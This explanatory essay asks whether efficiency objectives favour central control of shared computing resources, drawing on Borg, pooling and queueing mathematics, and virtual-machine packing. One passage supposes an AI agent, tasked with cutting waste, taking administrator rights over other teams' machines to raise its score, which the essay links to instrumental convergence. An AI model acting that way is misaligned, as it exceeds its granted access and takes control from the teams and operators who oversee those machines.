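# Why efficiency objectives push optimizers toward centralizing control over shared resources

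## What counts as centralizing control over a shared resource?

A shared resource is capacity that several parties draw on, such as the machines in a datacenter, their memory, the electricity that powers them, or a common budget. One party centralizes control over it when that party comes to decide how everyone may use all of it. Organizations do this for many reasons, commonly to save resources. A manager who has to serve the same customers with fewer machines will often find it easiest to put all the machines under one plan. An AI system given the same instruction might do the same, and some AI safety researchers worry that it would then try to put itself in charge.

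### Machines, schedulers and objectives

Most of the engineering evidence comes from large datacenters, where machines are grouped into clusters. The machines in a cluster share one fast network, so programs on different machines can work closely together. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes in detail Borg, the system Google uses to run its clusters. Borg divides machines into sets called cells and manages each cell as a unit. The median cell had about 10,000 machines.

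A virtual machine is a program that imitates a complete computer. One physical machine can run several, each with its own operating system and share of processor and memory, and an operator can move one to other hardware while it runs. Cloud companies rent out much of their capacity as virtual machines. Google runs most programs in Borg without them to avoid the overhead, and uses lighter methods to keep programs separate.

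A scheduler is software that decides which job runs on which machine and when. For each waiting task, Borg's scheduler finds machines that meet the task's requirements and have enough room, counting space occupied by lower-priority tasks. It then scores those machines and picks one of the best. Routine scheduling can also involve deciding whose work stops. If the chosen machine is too full, Borg kills lower-priority tasks there until the new one fits, then puts the killed tasks back in the queue.

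It is also a simple optimizer. An optimizer is a person, program or AI agent that searches for the action that scores best on an objective. An efficiency objective is a goal that scores outcomes by how little capacity, energy or time they take for a given amount of work. The amount of work has to be fixed because otherwise switching everything off would score best.

### Waste depends on what is counted

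Waste is whatever the efficiency objective counts as unneeded use, and two reasonable ways of counting can give different results for the same building. If all of a machine's processor cores are rented but half its memory is free, nobody can use that memory, because a program also needs cores. Engineers call such capacity stranded. A count of busy processors shows no waste on this machine. Babak Falsafi, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, writes in Computer Architecture Today (2025) that cloud providers have seen up to 25 percent of their memory stranded in this way.

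Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the industry's standard measure of energy efficiency, can improve even when a facility uses more energy for the same work. PUE is the total power a facility takes in divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment, so lower is better. A site that draws 120 units and delivers 100 to its servers has a PUE of 1.2. If the operator installs worse servers that need 150 units for the same work, while cooling and power conversion still take 20, the PUE falls to 170/150, or about 1.13, even though the site uses 50 more units. Falsafi adds that the fans inside servers count as computing equipment, so running servers hot, which makes the fans work harder, can also lower the ratio.

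European regulators are about to put this ratio on a label. The European Commission proposed a rating scheme for datacenters on 21 September 2026, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). In the July draft, summarized in Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a PUE of 1.15 or less earns an A, so the invented site above would reach the top grade by buying worse servers. Water gets a separate grade, so a site that cools by evaporation could do well on one scale and badly on the other, and an optimizer would behave differently depending on which grade its owner cared about.

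Google's engineers met a related problem with machines for AI. A training job that needs 100 chips cannot start with 99, but while it waits for the last one, a measure of occupancy counts the 99 as in use. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes multiplying three shares: the share of the fleet's total chip time in which jobs hold everything they need, the share of that time that goes into saved progress (so work lost in a crash counts as waste), and the program's ideal running time divided by its actual running time. In a hypothetical fleet where these shares are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50, the product is only 0.38, although the fleet looks almost full.

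Idle machines are harder to classify. Headroom is capacity that an operator leaves idle to absorb spikes in demand and failures. Google keeps a good deal of it in Borg's cells, and Wongpanich and colleagues note that a scheduler may leave some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly. Optimizing for an objective that counts every idle machine as waste would remove this reserve.

Verma and colleagues removed the spare capacity, but only in simulation, to make a clean comparison. In a method they call cell compaction, they took machines out of a copy of a cell and repacked the whole workload from scratch, repeating this until the work no longer fitted. This measures how many machines a scheduling policy needs for a given load, which average utilization does not. Google would not want to run the cell with so few machines.

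A count of buildings can also mislead. Consolidation means moving work onto fewer machines so that the operator can switch off or reuse the others, and governments have pursued it by closing whole sites. US federal agencies planned to close 46 datacenters in fiscal year 2020 and closed 96, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. But they made only mixed progress on goals such as reducing underused servers.

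### Pooling, knowing, deciding and owning

Centralizing a resource may mean any of four changes. Pooling lets all users draw on one stock of capacity, but does not determine who decides how it is used. Centralizing information puts the record of who is using what in one place. Centralizing decisions lets one party decide who uses what. Centralizing ownership gives one party the title, normally with the right to sell. These changes are easy to confuse because they often happen together.

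Cloud computing has probably added to the confusion between pooling a resource and centralizing control over it. *Resource pooling*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards institute NIST, describes a provider that assigns and reassigns capacity among many customers, who generally have no control over exactly where their work runs. This definition combines a shared stock with a single decision-maker. Cloud companies operate that way, but a shared stock does not require a single decision-maker.

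*Omega* (Schwarzkopf, Konwinski and colleagues, 2013) describes a Google system that pools machines without a central allocator. All the machines in a cell form one pool, and one master record lists every allocation. Several schedulers each hold a copy of the record, make their own choices and write them back to the master. When two claims conflict, at most one succeeds, and the losing scheduler updates its copy and tries again. The schedulers must still agree on when a machine is full and on a common scale of importance for jobs.

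A shared record can still become a means of control. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, written for the engineers who set internet standards, Nottingham observes that a single global "source of truth", such as the root of the internet's naming system, is centralized by nature. Nottingham also observes that a party with unavoidable access to other people's communications can watch them and sometimes block them. A record-keeper who can only publish entries has information, but the power to refuse an entry gives some control over the resource.

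Control here means the right and the practical ability to decide how a resource is used. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In the paper's model, a boss always has the right to overrule a subordinate. But a boss who knows too little about the options does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, provided their interests overlap somewhat, because an uninformed choice could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority. An overloaded boss can lose control this way without giving up any right, and so, presumably, could an operator who approves a program's plans without time to check them.

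A single controller is one decision-maker whose choices determine how the whole resource is used, however many computers it runs on. Each Borg cell has a controlling program, the Borgmaster, which runs as five copies so that the cell can survive a failure, but only one elected copy at a time can make changes. *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, an essay by the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin reprinted by FEE, also distinguishes the number of computers in a system from the number of people or organizations that ultimately control them. The Borgmaster still works within limits that others set. Google decides outside Borg how much quota to offer, and a user's quota caps how much their jobs may request at one time.

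Knowing who owns a resource also doesn't settle who controls it, because ownership consists of several rights that different parties can hold. Schlager and Ostrom, in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, distinguished five, mostly with examples from fisheries: the rights to enter, to take fish, to manage the fishery, to exclude others, and to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion. Alaskan salmon fishers could sell their permits but had no direct part in making the rules. On the Turkish coast, a cooperative ran a lagoon that it leased from the government. It restricted membership to residents of three nearby villages and chased off intruders, but could not sell its rights to manage and exclude.

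The same questions apply to a more familiar case, in which the residents of a street share five cars and book them on an online calendar, first come, first served. The cars are pooled, and the calendar holds the booking information in one place. A leasing firm may own the cars, but each resident still decides when to drive, within a rule that all of them accepted. If one resident is then given the power to cancel and reassign any booking, control moves to that person, even though the cars, the calendar and the owner are the same.

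In a restaurant franchise, head office sets the menu, while local owners own the kitchens and hire the staff. This centralizes decisions about the menu without pooling any resources between branches. An idle fryer in one town can't serve customers queuing in another, and letting head office choose the decor as well wouldn't change that.

A town's water supply is mostly centralized, with one reservoir, one set of gauges, one operator who opens the valves, and often a public owner. Households still decide how much to draw, unless a drought brings restrictions. If the council hires a private company to run the works, the company makes the operating decisions, but the town still owns the pipes. If, some years later, only the company's engineers understand the valves, the council still has the right to overrule them but can seldom use it effectively.

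### Three routes to a single controller

An efficiency objective can lead to central control because designers choose it to save capacity. Verma and colleagues name efficient use of Google's machines as a primary goal of Borg, and say that a few percentage points of utilization can be worth millions of dollars. Public bodies reason the same way. GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2023) reports that the federal datacenter effort cut spending and projected costs by $6.6 billion over fiscal years 2012 to 2021, though this figure is weak evidence about control because it combines the results of 24 agencies with their own savings goals. Designers can also choose to limit centralization. Google keeps its cells independent of one another so that an operator's mistake or a failure in one is less likely to spread, and this is its main argument against larger cells, more than any technical limit.

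Competition can produce the same result without anyone planning it. If organizations with central control have lower costs, they can undercut their rivals, grow, and be copied. Nottingham notes that economies of scale can lead to concentration, and he describes a related pressure in email. The email protocols let anyone run a mail server, but defences against spam have made running one so laborious that many people use a large provider instead. The example fits only loosely, because these users were avoiding the need for expertise and upkeep more than they were saving on machines.

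The optimizer may also acquire control itself. An AI agent tasked with cutting waste on one team's machines might obtain administrator rights over other teams' machines, because controlling more machines would let it achieve a better score. This possibility is based on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and power.

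Each of these routes needs its own evidence. Borg's savings give Google's engineers a reason to build a central scheduler, but they don't show that the scheduler would seek a larger cell, because it only chooses which machine runs a waiting task and cannot take over another cell. A market may have a few large providers because of brands or cheap capital, and might look much the same if central scheduling saved nothing. If an AI agent seized permissions in a test, that would not prove that central control cuts waste, because the agent might have been wrong about what it would gain.

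### Ten teams and their machines

In a simple example, ten teams in one company run their work on identical machines. Each team needs 100 machines on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 20. If daily need follows a bell curve, a team needs between 80 and 120 machines on about two days in three.

The company has to decide how many machines to have and, separately, how to run them. Each team could own its machines and keep them to itself. The teams could pool their machines and take whatever is free. They could also pool them and let a single scheduler assign every machine. Or the company could own all the machines and give each team a fixed block to run as it likes, which would centralize only ownership.

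The waste due to separate control is how much more is wasted when several parties decide separately over resources than when one controller manages them together. A fair measurement changes only who decides. Comparing ten private stocks with one centrally scheduled pool also changes whether the resources are pooled, so the measured saving includes whatever pooling would have saved without the scheduler. The size of any saving also depends on whether the teams' busy days tend to coincide, which the example doesn't specify.

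## Why does one shared pool need less capacity than several separate ones?

The ten teams need 1,000 machines in total on an average day, whether or not they pool. Pooling can reduce the headroom they need on top of that. Suppose the company wants each team's stock, or the shared pool, to cover average need plus three standard deviations. If daily need follows a bell curve, that leaves a shortage about one day in 740. Each separate team then needs 100 + (3 × 20) = 160 machines, or 1,600 for all ten. One pool needs only about 1,190 if the teams' busy days are unrelated, because on most days low need in some teams partly offsets high need in others.

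### The square-root effect

Pooling saves machines because, when teams' needs vary independently, the standard deviation of their total grows more slowly than the number of teams. The variances add, and variance is the square of the standard deviation. One team has a variance of 20² = 400, so the total need of ten teams has a variance of 4,000 and a standard deviation of about 63. Three times that is about 190 machines of headroom, compared with 600 for ten separate teams. In general, n such teams need 60n machines of headroom if they stay separate and 60√n if they pool.

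*Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem* (Eppen, 1979) proved a version of this for a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many customers will want one. Ordering too many or too few costs the seller money. If several sellers combine their stock, and their demands follow the same distribution but are unrelated, their total expected cost from these errors grows only as the square root of the number of sellers. Using a multiple other than three standard deviations would not change the proportions, since pooling shrinks any fixed multiple by the same factor.

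In *Centralisation of Inventories and the "Square Root Law"*, Maister (1976) examined a cruder rule from logistics, that a company's total inventory is proportional to the square root of the number of places where it keeps stock. Under that rule, moving from ten warehouses to one would cut inventory by 68 percent. In the machine example, headroom falls by 68 percent, from 600 to 190, but the total falls by only 26 percent because pooling doesn't reduce average need. If the teams' needs were steadier, with a standard deviation of 5 instead of 20, the total would fall by 9 percent, from 1,150 to about 1,047.

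The capacity the pool needs also depends heavily on whether the teams' busy days coincide. Correlation measures this on a scale where 0 means their needs are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. If every pair of teams has the same correlation ρ, the variance of their total need is 400n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For ten teams at a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 22,000 and the standard deviation is 148, so the pool needs about 1,445 machines.

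| Correlation between teams | Machines for a pool of ten | Saving against 1,600 | Headroom per team in a very large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,190 | 410 | close to 0 |
| 0.1 | 1,262 | 338 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1,445 | 155 | 42 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 0 | 60 |

The last column shows how much headroom each team needs when the pool is very large. Teams with unrelated needs require almost no headroom, but with a correlation of only 0.1, each team still needs 19 machines of headroom however large the pool gets, because pooling can't smooth out a rise in demand that hits everyone at once. Ten teams at an online retailer would all be busy in the week of a big sale, and an estimate that treated their needs as independent would leave the company short of machines that week.

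Pooling saves more capacity when teams' peaks alternate than when their demands are independent. If one team works by day and another by night, the same machines can serve both. *Borg* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020), which analysed a month of records from eight Google cells, reports that at midnight in California, a cell in Singapore, where it was mid-afternoon, carried a much higher load than the American cells. A pool spanning both places could in principle use this difference to save capacity, but only for work that tolerates the distance.

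Adding a team to a shared pool saves more machines when the pool is already large. The second team to join needs 100 machines on average and raises the shared headroom by about 25. Alone, it would have needed 60 machines of headroom, so the company saves 35. The tenth team raises the headroom by only 10, which saves 50, and the hundredth saves 57. If teams chose freely between pools, the largest would offer the biggest saving and would become more attractive as it grew.

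Large pools gain little by merging with each other. Two pools of five teams need about 1,268 machines in total, which already saves four-fifths of the 410 machines that a single pool of ten would save. Two pools of 100 teams need 21,200 machines in total, and merging them saves about 350, or less than 2 percent. The square-root effect is therefore a strong reason for teams to share machines instead of keeping their own, but it gives little reason to combine a whole company's machines into one pool.

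Pooling also changes who suffers from a shortage. With separate stocks, at least one of the ten teams runs short about one day in 75, while the others are unaffected. The pool runs short about one day in 740, but then any team could be affected, so the teams need a way to decide who goes without.

### Idle machines beside waiting work

So far each team's need has been one number per day. But work arrives from minute to minute, and separate pools waste capacity whenever a task waits for a machine in one pool while a machine in another is idle. Telephone engineers knew this problem long before datacenters existed. *Resource Sharing For Efficiency in Traffic Systems* (Smith and Whitt, 1981) describes two groups of lines between telephone exchanges, one with 10 lines and the other with 8. A call can fail because one group is full even though the other has free lines. If demand averages 70 percent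 of capacity in each group and calls arrive at random, the standard formula for blocked calls gives a failure rate of 7.9 percent for the larger group and 10 percent for the smaller. With all 18 lines in one group, it gives 3.6 percent.

Tasks in a datacenter can usually wait, so they queue when capacity runs short. For a single machine with random arrivals and random task lengths, the average queue is load / (1 − load), where load is the share of capacity in use. At 90 percent load the average queue is 9 tasks, at 99 percent it is 99, and at 99.9 percent it is 999. An operator who wants little idle capacity therefore has to run at the loads where queues grow fastest.

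Sharing even a small part of the capacity greatly shortens these queues. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2012), in *On the Power of (Even a Little) Resource Pooling*, modelled many stations, each with its own stream of tasks and its own server. Without changing total capacity, they moved a fraction p of every server's capacity to one common server, which always works on the longest queue. A local server is idle whenever its own station has no work, while the common server is idle only when every station is empty.

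To see what happens to the queues, let s(i) be the share of stations where at least i tasks are waiting, so that s(0) = 1. When the system has settled down, the shares satisfy

load × s(i − 1) = (1 − p) × s(i) + p

for as long as s(i) stays above zero. The left side is the rate at which new tasks push a queue to length i or beyond. On the right are the two ways in which tasks leave such queues. Local servers take some of them, and the common server spends its whole capacity p there, because it goes after the longest queues. If p is zero, each share is simply the load times the one before, so long queues become rare but never disappear. If p is positive, each step also subtracts a fixed amount, and after a finite number of steps the share reaches zero. With 5 percent of capacity in common and a load of 99 percent, hardly any station has more than 39 tasks waiting.

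Adding up the shares gives the average queue. The values below come from the exact solution for very many stations.

| Share of capacity in common | Average queue at 90% load | At 99% load | At 99.9% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| 0.2% | 8.4 | 74 | 385 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 24 | 59 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 9.6 | 19 |

When stations share no capacity, raising the load from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the average queue ten times as long, but when 5 percent of capacity is shared, the same increase adds only 35 tasks to the average queue. Near full load, the average queue grows like the logarithm of 1 / (1 − load) in base 1 / (1 − p), where p is the shared fraction of capacity. This formula describes growth as load approaches 100 percent and is a poor estimate at ordinary loads. With 5 percent of capacity shared and 99 percent load, it gives about 90 tasks, while the exact solution gives 24.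 The exact solution is accurate for systems of moderate size, as Tsitsiklis and Xu found average queues close to it when they simulated 100 stations.

Sharing reduces waiting time more than it reduces the number of machines needed. When stations share 5 percent of their capacity, they can run at 90 percent load with an average queue of 5.2 tasks. To keep queues that short without sharing, they could run at only about 84 percent load, so they would need about 7 percent more capacity for the same work. When they share 20 percent, the equivalent figure is about 22 percent more capacity. At half load, sharing helps little because the average queue is only one task without it.

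The same mathematics describes a system in which one central server does all the work but knows the length of every queue only part of the time. With probability p it serves the longest queue, and otherwise it picks a station at random and wastes its turn if nobody is waiting there. Xu (2011), in *On the Power of Centralization in Distributed Processing*, the master's thesis where the model first appeared, points out that a larger p requires more communication between the stations and the centre, which takes money and energy. The table suggests that a designer could stop well short of complete information.

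### Google's experiments with Borg

These models assume many similar stations and simple tasks. Verma and colleagues at Google tested pooling on real workloads, using cell compaction to find how few machines each policy needs. They chose 15 Borg cells of various sizes, leaving out test cells, special-purpose cells and any with fewer than 5,000 machines. They used data on what each cell was running on the afternoon of 1 October 2014, and they say that other dates gave similar results. They then repacked the work under different policies in a simulator containing Borg's own scheduling code.

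The simulator removed machines at random, to keep the mix of machine types realistic, so the number of machines needed varied from run to run. Verma and colleagues ran each experiment 11 times per cell and reported the 90th percentile, which is more useful than an average to an operator who wants to be reasonably sure that the work will fit. They also allowed up to 0.2 percent of tasks to keep waiting if only a handful of machines could take them. The percentages that follow compare each policy with the smallest single cell that could hold the work.

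Many organizations keep separate clusters for services that people use directly and for batch jobs, which run in the background and can wait. At Google, separating production work from the rest would take 20 to 30 percent more machines in the median cell, a group of machines managed as one unit. Production jobs such as Gmail and web search reserve capacity for rare spikes, and most of it is idle the rest of the time. Borg, Google's cluster manager, runs batch jobs on this idle capacity, which supports about a fifth of the work in a median cell. When a machine runs short of resources, Borg slows or kills batch tasks rather than production tasks, so the saving depends on some users accepting worse service than others.

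In most Borg cells, thousands of users share the machines. In another experiment, Verma and colleagues simulated giving a private cell to every user with at least 100 tebibytes of memory (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). Across the five cells tested, Google would have needed 2 to 16 times as many cells and 20 to 150 percent more machines. They also split whole cells into two, five or ten smaller ones and assigned the jobs at random. They report that this would take "significantly more machines", but show the amounts only in a graph.

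Borg lets users request processor time in thousandths of a core and memory in bytes, whereas cloud companies commonly sell fixed sizes. In a related test, rounding each production request up to the next power of two would have required 30 to 50 percent more resources in the median case. Even within one pool, each user would hold a margin that nobody else could use, so the waste resembles that of separate stocks on a small scale.

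The square-root effect can't explain savings as large as these. In the ten-team arithmetic, merging two pools of about 10,000 machines each saved less than 2 percent, and many Borg cells are about that size. Cell compaction also packs the work of a single moment, so its results don't include savings from one team's busy day offsetting another's quiet one. The Borg savings come largely from lending out reserved capacity and from filling gaps on individual machines. A cell may have plenty of free memory in total but no single machine with enough for a large task, and this happens more often in small cells.

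Programs that share a machine could slow each other down, because they compete for parts of the processor that Borg doesn't allocate. Verma and colleagues checked this by measuring processor cycles per instruction in about 12,000 production tasks over a week. Tasks in shared cells needed about 3 percent more cycles per instruction than tasks in dedicated ones. The two groups may have been running different programs, so the researchers also measured the Borglet, a small Borg program that runs on every machine. It ran 1.19 times as fast in dedicated cells, though they think this figure somewhat exaggerates the difference because it gives too much weight to lightly loaded machines.

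They conclude that sharing is worthwhile even with this worst figure. For processor time alone, the net gain would then be small, since a 19 percent slowdown uses up nearly all of a 20 percent saving in machines. But the saving also applies to memory and disk, and with the 3 percent figure it is much larger than the slowdown.

Nearly all of these results are simulations from 2014. In a related test in a working cell, Google lent out reserved capacity more aggressively than usual for a week in November 2013, then tried a middle setting for another week. Programs ran out of memory slightly more often, but Google judged the gain worth it and adopted the middle setting in other cells.

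Google later went further in the same direction. Tirmazi and colleagues compared May 2019 with May 2011 and found that by 2019 users' requests added up to well over 100 percent of the cells' capacity, for both processors and memory. Google was relying on most jobs using less than they requested. In 2011 it had been more cautious with memory, where a wrong guess means killing a task instead of slowing it. The share of capacity that programs consumed had not risen much across whole cells, but users could place more work on the same machines, so Google had less need to buy new ones. These observations of pooled cells make it plausible that pooling still reduces the capacity needed, but they don't show how many machines divided cells would have needed in 2019.

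### When pooling makes things worse

The usual argument for pooling assumes that the jobs are alike. If one clerk handles one-minute jobs, another handles ten-minute jobs, and each is busy 80 percent of the time, then with random arrivals customers with short jobs wait 2 minutes on average and those with long jobs wait 20. Ten customers in eleven bring short jobs, so the overall average is about 3.6 minutes. If the clerks share a single line, the average wait rises to about 4.9 minutes for both groups, by a standard approximation. Most customers are worse off because they now wait behind long jobs.

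Whether this pool is inefficient again depends on how the objective weights waiting times. Pooling raises the average wait from 3.6 to 4.9 minutes if each customer counts equally, but lowers it from 11 to 4.9 if each minute of work counts equally, because the long jobs make up half the work and their waits become much shorter. An optimizer with the first objective would keep the lines separate, and one with the second would merge them.

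*To pool or not to pool in call centers* divides the effect of pooling into a pooling factor, which always helps, and a mix factor, which can outweigh it when calls are of different kinds. An earlier Bell Labs analysis, *Sharing Servers in Non-Markovian Queueing Systems with Delay Objectives* (1988), determines how many servers are needed to meet a target delay for each stream of work. It finds that sharing is efficient as long as the streams' service times don't differ too much.

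An operator can also protect short jobs while keeping some of a pool's flexibility. In *To Pool or Not to Pool?*, Van Dijk (2002) simulated a Dutch post office with five counters at 90 percent load. With a single line, customers of every type waited 259 seconds on average. The alternative had separate counters for short and long banking jobs and for postal business, with priorities and rules that let some customers overflow to another counter. The average wait fell to 84 seconds for short banking jobs and 190 for postal business, and even long banking jobs waited slightly less, at 254 seconds. Because this is one simulated office and Van Dijk describes the overflow rules only briefly, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

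Google's jobs vary far more in size than a post office's customers. Tirmazi and colleagues found that the largest 1 percent of jobs accounted for more than 99 percent of the processor time and memory used. They apply a classic formula for a single server, in which the average wait, in units of the average job's length, is

load / (1 − load) × (C² + 1) / 2

where C² is the variance of job sizes divided by the square of their mean. If C² is 1, a common textbook assumption, the average wait at half load is one job length. For the 2019 processor data C² is about 23,000, and the formula gives a wait of nearly 12,000 job lengths at the same load. A cell with thousands of machines is nothing like a single server, as Tirmazi and colleagues point out, and one huge job can't block all of it as easily. But they conclude that small jobs need either priority over the huge ones or some isolation from them.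 Giving them priority would leave the pool intact and change only the order of service.

People may also work differently when they share a queue. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2015), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, studied a Californian emergency department that gave up its pooled queue in August 2008. Before the change, a nurse assigned each patient to a doctor only when a bed became free. Afterwards, the nurse assigned a doctor at the first assessment, and each doctor ran a fixed set of beds. An area for less serious cases, which kept its old system, served as the comparison. Relative to that area, the average length of stay fell by 17 percent, or 39 minutes for a patient of medium severity. The average wait fell by 9 percent, or four minutes, although queueing theory predicts that separate queues lengthen waits.

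In their 2013 working paper, the researchers explain why the doctors may have become faster. The department paid doctors a flat rate per shift, and under the old system a doctor who slowed down near the end of a shift left more waiting patients to colleagues. Under the new system, doctors could see which waiting patients were theirs and could free their own beds for those patients.

The old system was barely a pool, however, because the nurse assigned patients to doctors in strict rotation, regardless of how busy each doctor was. The reform also gave each doctor control over particular beds, which may have contributed as much to the improvement as splitting the queue did. Song, Armony and Roels (2024) reproduced the basic finding in two online experiments with healthcare tasks, which makes it less likely that something peculiar to one hospital caused it. In *Pooling Queues with Strategic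 Servers*, Armony, Roels and Song (2021) built a game-theoretic model based on the idea that workers treat customers differently when those customers are clearly their own.

Pooling can also affect whether customers join a queue. Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) modelled customers who dislike waiting and look at the queue before deciding whether to join. These customers consider their own wait but ignore the delay they cause for those behind them, so a shared line that looks attractive to each newcomer can become too crowded for everyone. In some of their numerical examples, pooling the queues reduced social welfare, roughly the value of the service to customers minus the cost of their waiting, by more than 95 percent. The loss can grow as the system gets larger.

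Early versions of Google's Borg were bad at stopping one task from disturbing others on the same machine. According to Verma and colleagues, some users inflated their requests so that Borg would place fewer tasks next to theirs, which lowered utilization, and a few asked for machines or cells of their own. Google responded by isolating tasks from each other better.

### Rules for a common pool

The teams' pool of 1,190 machines is large enough only if teams let others use their idle machines. If every team holds on to 160 in case tomorrow is busy, the company needs 1,600 again. *Incentivizing Resource Pooling* studies this problem for self-interested servers, each with its own stream of jobs, and looks for ways to make helping one another worthwhile. The teams would also have to know which machines are free and agree on who yields in a shortage. A scheduler with authority over every machine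 could handle all of this, but so might a shared record and a rule that every team had accepted.

Most of the evidence on pooling gives little indication of which of these works better. When Verma and colleagues split a cell, they divided both the pool and its scheduler's reach, and one central scheduler still ran each part. The Californian hospital changed its queue and the doctors' control over beds at the same time. The terms also overlap, since Xu's thesis calls the fraction p the amount of centralization, and a year later Tsitsiklis and Xu used the same p and equations in an article to show the benefits of "resource pooling".

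Tsitsiklis and Xu also mention an older result for a system with no common server. Each arriving task joins the shorter of two randomly chosen queues. By the formula they cite, the average queue at 99 percent load is about 5 tasks, compared with 99 when each station handles only its own tasks. Any station can take any task, so the pooling is complete, but nobody directs the whole system. The case for pooling is therefore strong, at least for similar kinds of work, though it doesn't yet show that one party must decide how everyone uses the pool.

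## Why do packing virtual machines and saving power favour central planning?

A virtual machine has to fit entirely on one physical machine, so the best place for it depends on where all the others are. Power decisions also involve many machines at once, because an operator can switch off a server only when no programs are running on it, and one circuit may feed hundreds of servers. Packing and power are therefore good places to look for any advantage a single controller might have beyond the benefits of pooling alone.

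### Packing machines like boxes

Computer scientists treat placing virtual machines as a bin-packing problem. The physical machines are bins of fixed size, the virtual machines are items, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. Suppose each physical machine has 10 units of memory, and six virtual machines need 3, 3, 4, 7, 7 and 6 units. The total is 30 units, so three physical machines might be enough.

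The simplest method, first fit, goes through the machines in a fixed order and puts each item on the first one with room. If the six items arrive in the order above, the first three fill one machine and the other three need one each, for a total of four. First-fit decreasing sorts the items from largest to smallest before placing them. The two 7s and the 6 each go on a separate machine, then the 4 joins the 6 and a 3 joins each 7, which exactly fills three machines.

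Sorting doesn't always find the best packing. Items of 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3 fit on two machines, each with a 4 and two 3s. But first-fit decreasing puts the two 4s together, which leaves 2 units that no item can use, and so it needs three machines. With one resource, the method never needs more than 11/9 of the minimum number of machines plus two-thirds of a machine. Finding the true minimum is much harder because bin packing is NP-hard, so no known method is both fast and exact in every case. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to assign 100 virtual machines to 50 physical ones.

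A physical machine has several resources, and any of them can run out first. Suppose each machine has 12 cores and 96 gigabytes of memory. One team runs calculations that need 8 cores and 16 gigabytes each, and another runs databases that need 4 cores and 80 gigabytes each. One calculation and one database fill a machine exactly, so ten of each need ten machines. If the teams keep to their own machines, they need twenty, because one machine can't fit two calculations or two databases. These sizes match unusually well, and sharing machines would save less with real workloads.

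Computer scientists call this version vector bin packing. *Optimal Placement Algorithms for Virtual Machines* (2010) cites a proof that, under a standard assumption, no fast method can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the minimum when there are two resources. Planners can still do better by looking at every resource. *De-Fragmenting the Cloud* (Mishra, 2015) describes processors that sit unused because their machine's network link is full. A placement scheme that accounted for all the main resources reduced such waste by up to 15 percent compared with network-based schemes, and fit up to 20 percent more applications.

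Free space scattered over separate hosts can also be useless, as in Borg's smaller cells. Ten hosts with 4 gigabytes free on each can't start a virtual machine that needs 8. The problem is stricter on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Nvidia lets operators split one GPU into slices for different users, but a job can start only at certain positions. If a two-slice job has to start at an even-numbered position, it can't use free slices at positions 1 and 2, even though they are side by side. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (2025) gives an example in which a best-fit scheduler ignores these positions and has to reject a job despite having enough free slices. According to *OrigaMIG* (2026), short-sighted placement can also increase the number of GPUs in use.

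An operator can repair a bad packing by moving virtual machines while they run, but whether the moves happen can depend on who controls them. In the first example, suppose the three small items belong to one team and the three large ones to another, and the six items occupy four machines. The team with the large items can't help, because none of them fits anywhere else. The team with the small items could free a machine by spreading them over the other three, but it has a full machine to itself and gains nothing from the move. A controller with power over all six items would make the three moves at once. The team with the small items might make them too, if the company charged it for the machine.

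### How good does the plan have to be?

Lee and Tang (2026), in *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement*, cite an estimate from Microsoft's cloud engineers that a large provider could save around $100 million a year by reducing fragmentation by 1 percent. They tested placement rules on about 4.6 million requests for virtual machines that Microsoft's Azure cloud received over 14 days. Each rule had to place a virtual machine as soon as the request came in, and they scored it by the total time that physical machines had anything running on them.

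Among rules that didn't know when a virtual machine would leave, first fit scored best on average. Best fit, which picks the machine with the least room left over, came close. The theoretical guarantees would have been a poor guide. With two resources and lifetimes between one hour and 100 hours, first fit is guaranteed only to use no more than 205 times the minimum machine time, and best fit has no guarantee. In practice, it helped most never to open a new machine while a running one had room.

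Packing improved when Lee and Tang gave the rules exact departure times. The best rule put each virtual machine on a physical machine due to empty at about the same time, so that no long-lived virtual machine kept a nearly empty physical machine running. But this rule did badly when the predicted lifetimes were wrong, and with large errors first fit was again among the best. A central planner therefore gains from detailed plans only if its forecasts are good. First fit needs little more than an up-to-date list of machines and their free space, which several schedulers could share.

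Dividing machines into separate groups still makes their use less efficient. *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* (2025), based on records from the German software company's cloud, reports that some hosts were overloaded while others were underused, and attributes part of this imbalance to the division of hosts into groups. As in the Borg experiments, the division splits the pool of machines as well as control over it.

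### Idle power

Packing frees machines, but whether it saves electricity depends on how much power a machine draws when it has little to do. Take a server that draws 100 watts when idle and 200 at full load, with power rising evenly in between. Ten of them at 20 percent load draw 120 watts each, or 1,200 in all, and do two servers' worth of work. If the operator moves this work onto three servers and switches off the other seven, the three draw 500 watts. In general,

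total power = servers switched on × idle power + total load × (full power − idle power)

where a total load of 2 means the work of two fully loaded servers. Moving work between servers doesn't change the second term, so the whole saving comes from switching servers off. If the seven empty servers stay on, they draw 700 watts and the total is 1,200 again. If power were exactly proportional to load, idle power would be zero and moving the work would save nothing.

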